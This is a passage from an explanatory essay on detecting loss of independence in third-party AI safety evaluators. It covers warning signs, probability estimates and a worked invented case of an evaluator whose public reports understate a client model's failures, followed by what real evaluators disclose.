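The direction of the disagreements is more informative, provided the back-checks either compare scores or include failures as well as passes. Chance errors should make the first evaluator too generous about as often as too harsh. If 12 scores differ noticeably and the first evaluator was more generous in at least 11, the probability of this by chance is about 0.3%. The two evaluators may still have used different methods, so they should compare them before anyone accuses the first of bias.

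### Changes in the relationship

An outsider can look for some signs of erosion in the evaluator's relationship with its client without repeating any tests, though each sign can have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Innocent cause | What helps to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The client replaces an evaluator after criticism | the contract was ending or rotation was due | whether the client planned the change before the report, and the old evaluator's account |
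| Testing gets shorter or narrower | the evaluator already knows the system | whether it still covers the areas where the evaluator found faults |
| The client removes more from reports | the evaluator has seen more secret material | whether the removed findings are mostly unfavourable |
| The evaluator reports fewer faults | the client fixed them | back-checks |
| Staff leave to work for the client | the client pays more, and the field is small | a colleague's repeat of their recent work |
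| The evaluator sells the client other services | the client values its skills | who sells the services, and whose pay depends on them |
| The evaluator reads documents instead of testing | it has already tested that part of the product | the share of conclusions that rest on its own tests |

A single sign is weak evidence. Suppose one evaluator in ten is losing its independence, and each sign is twice as likely to appear at such an evaluator as at a healthy one. Seeing one sign raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 18%. Seeing four raises it to 64% if the signs are independent of each other. They usually aren't, so 64% is probably too high. For example, a developer that doubles in size may hire an evaluator's staff, buy more services from it and have more secrets to protect, all without wanting a softer report.

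An outsider should also look at the order of events. A cut to an evaluator's scope is more concerning if it comes the month after a critical report than if it follows a schedule both sides agreed to two years earlier.

### Reviewing an invented evaluator

Suppose an evaluator called Alder tests models for a developer called Birch under three yearly contracts. Alder has a team of 12 and runs 60 pass-or-fail safety tests a year. A separate laboratory rechecks 20 randomly chosen passes every year.

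In the first contract, Birch guarantees only three months of access and may remove trade secrets and personal data from Alder's report. The second guarantees nine months but lets Birch remove any confidential information. The third guarantees the whole year but lets Birch remove anything not already public. Both sides are happy with the trade, because Alder's researchers see more each year and Birch worries less about leaks.

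| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of guaranteed access | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Share of Alder's income from other sources | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Requests for access that Birch granted | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Team members who did not leave for Birch | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Failed tests that reached the public report | 11 of 12 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
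| Back-checked passes that held up | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average of the six, as percentages | 74% | 80% | 78% |

Alder's access and finances improved every year. By the third year, Birch provided only 15% of Alder's income and could not easily send Alder's staff away. Someone who looked only at the contract's length and Alder's accounts would conclude that Alder had become more independent.

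**Closeness.** One person left Alder in the second year for Birch, the company they had been testing. Three more, a quarter of the team, followed in the third year. Birch may simply pay better, but Alder should still repeat some of the last tests these three ran and ask when they began discussing the jobs.

**Publication.** Birch removed one failed test from the first report and three from each of the next two. Alder reported fewer failures in the third year, so the share Birch removed rose from 33% to 60%. Alder's wider access might explain some of this. A referee could check whether the removed results contained secrets.

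**Accuracy.** The back-checks suggest that Birch's model failed more tests in the third year than in either of the first two, even though the failures Alder reported fell from 12 to nine to five. Six of the 20 passes back-checked in the third year were false. If the same share of all 55 passes that year was false, the model failed about 22 tests, made up of the five reported and another 16 or 17. The same calculation gives about 14 failures for each of the first two years. The public reports listed 11 failures, then six, then two.

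Twenty back-checks a year are too few to be sure of this. The true share of false passes in the third year could be from about 12% to 54%. If Alder's accuracy had not changed between the first year and the third, a gap this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The right response is to back-check the other 35 passes before accusing anyone.

The average score hides the failure because gains in one measure can offset losses in another. Nine more months of guaranteed access outweigh the extra false passes, so Alder scores higher in the third year than in the first. But access is useful only if it leads to accurate findings that reach the public. Changing the weights would not solve this, since a large enough gain could still hide a loss.

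Birch and Alder could instead agree on a minimum for each measure before the first contract. Suppose they required at least 80% of failed tests to appear in the public report and at least 90% of back-checked passes to be confirmed. Alder would have missed the first minimum in the second year, when its average score was highest, and both minimums in the third.

### Which figures AI evaluators publish

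An outsider could fill in only part of this table for a real AI evaluator. Some contract lengths are public, but the arrangements are too new to show a trend. Transluce and METR disclose some of their funding, but the fees in evaluation contracts are mostly private. Transluce has promised to publish the requests for access that OpenAI refused.

METR's table of the evidence behind its Anthropic assessment doesn't give the total number of findings or the share that Anthropic removed, so outsiders couldn't calculate the fifth row. Evaluators don't routinely report how many of their staff leave for developers, though public career profiles show some of these moves.

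System cards provide a rough record of which evaluators each developer uses. Someone could repeat the mapping in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* every year to see which groups disappear from the cards after publishing criticism. But an evaluator may disappear because its contract ended, it had no staff available or its later work was confidential, and the cards don't show which.

Nobody can fill in the last row, because AI has no regular programme of random back-checks. Even developers and evaluators don't know how many passes are false, and they can't count the findings that testers talked themselves out of recording.

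An evaluator doesn't need permission to publish its sources of income and the number of staff who left to work for developers. It may need a contract clause that lets it publish the number of refused requests and removed findings. Back-checks are harder to arrange because the developer has to give a second evaluator the same model and access.
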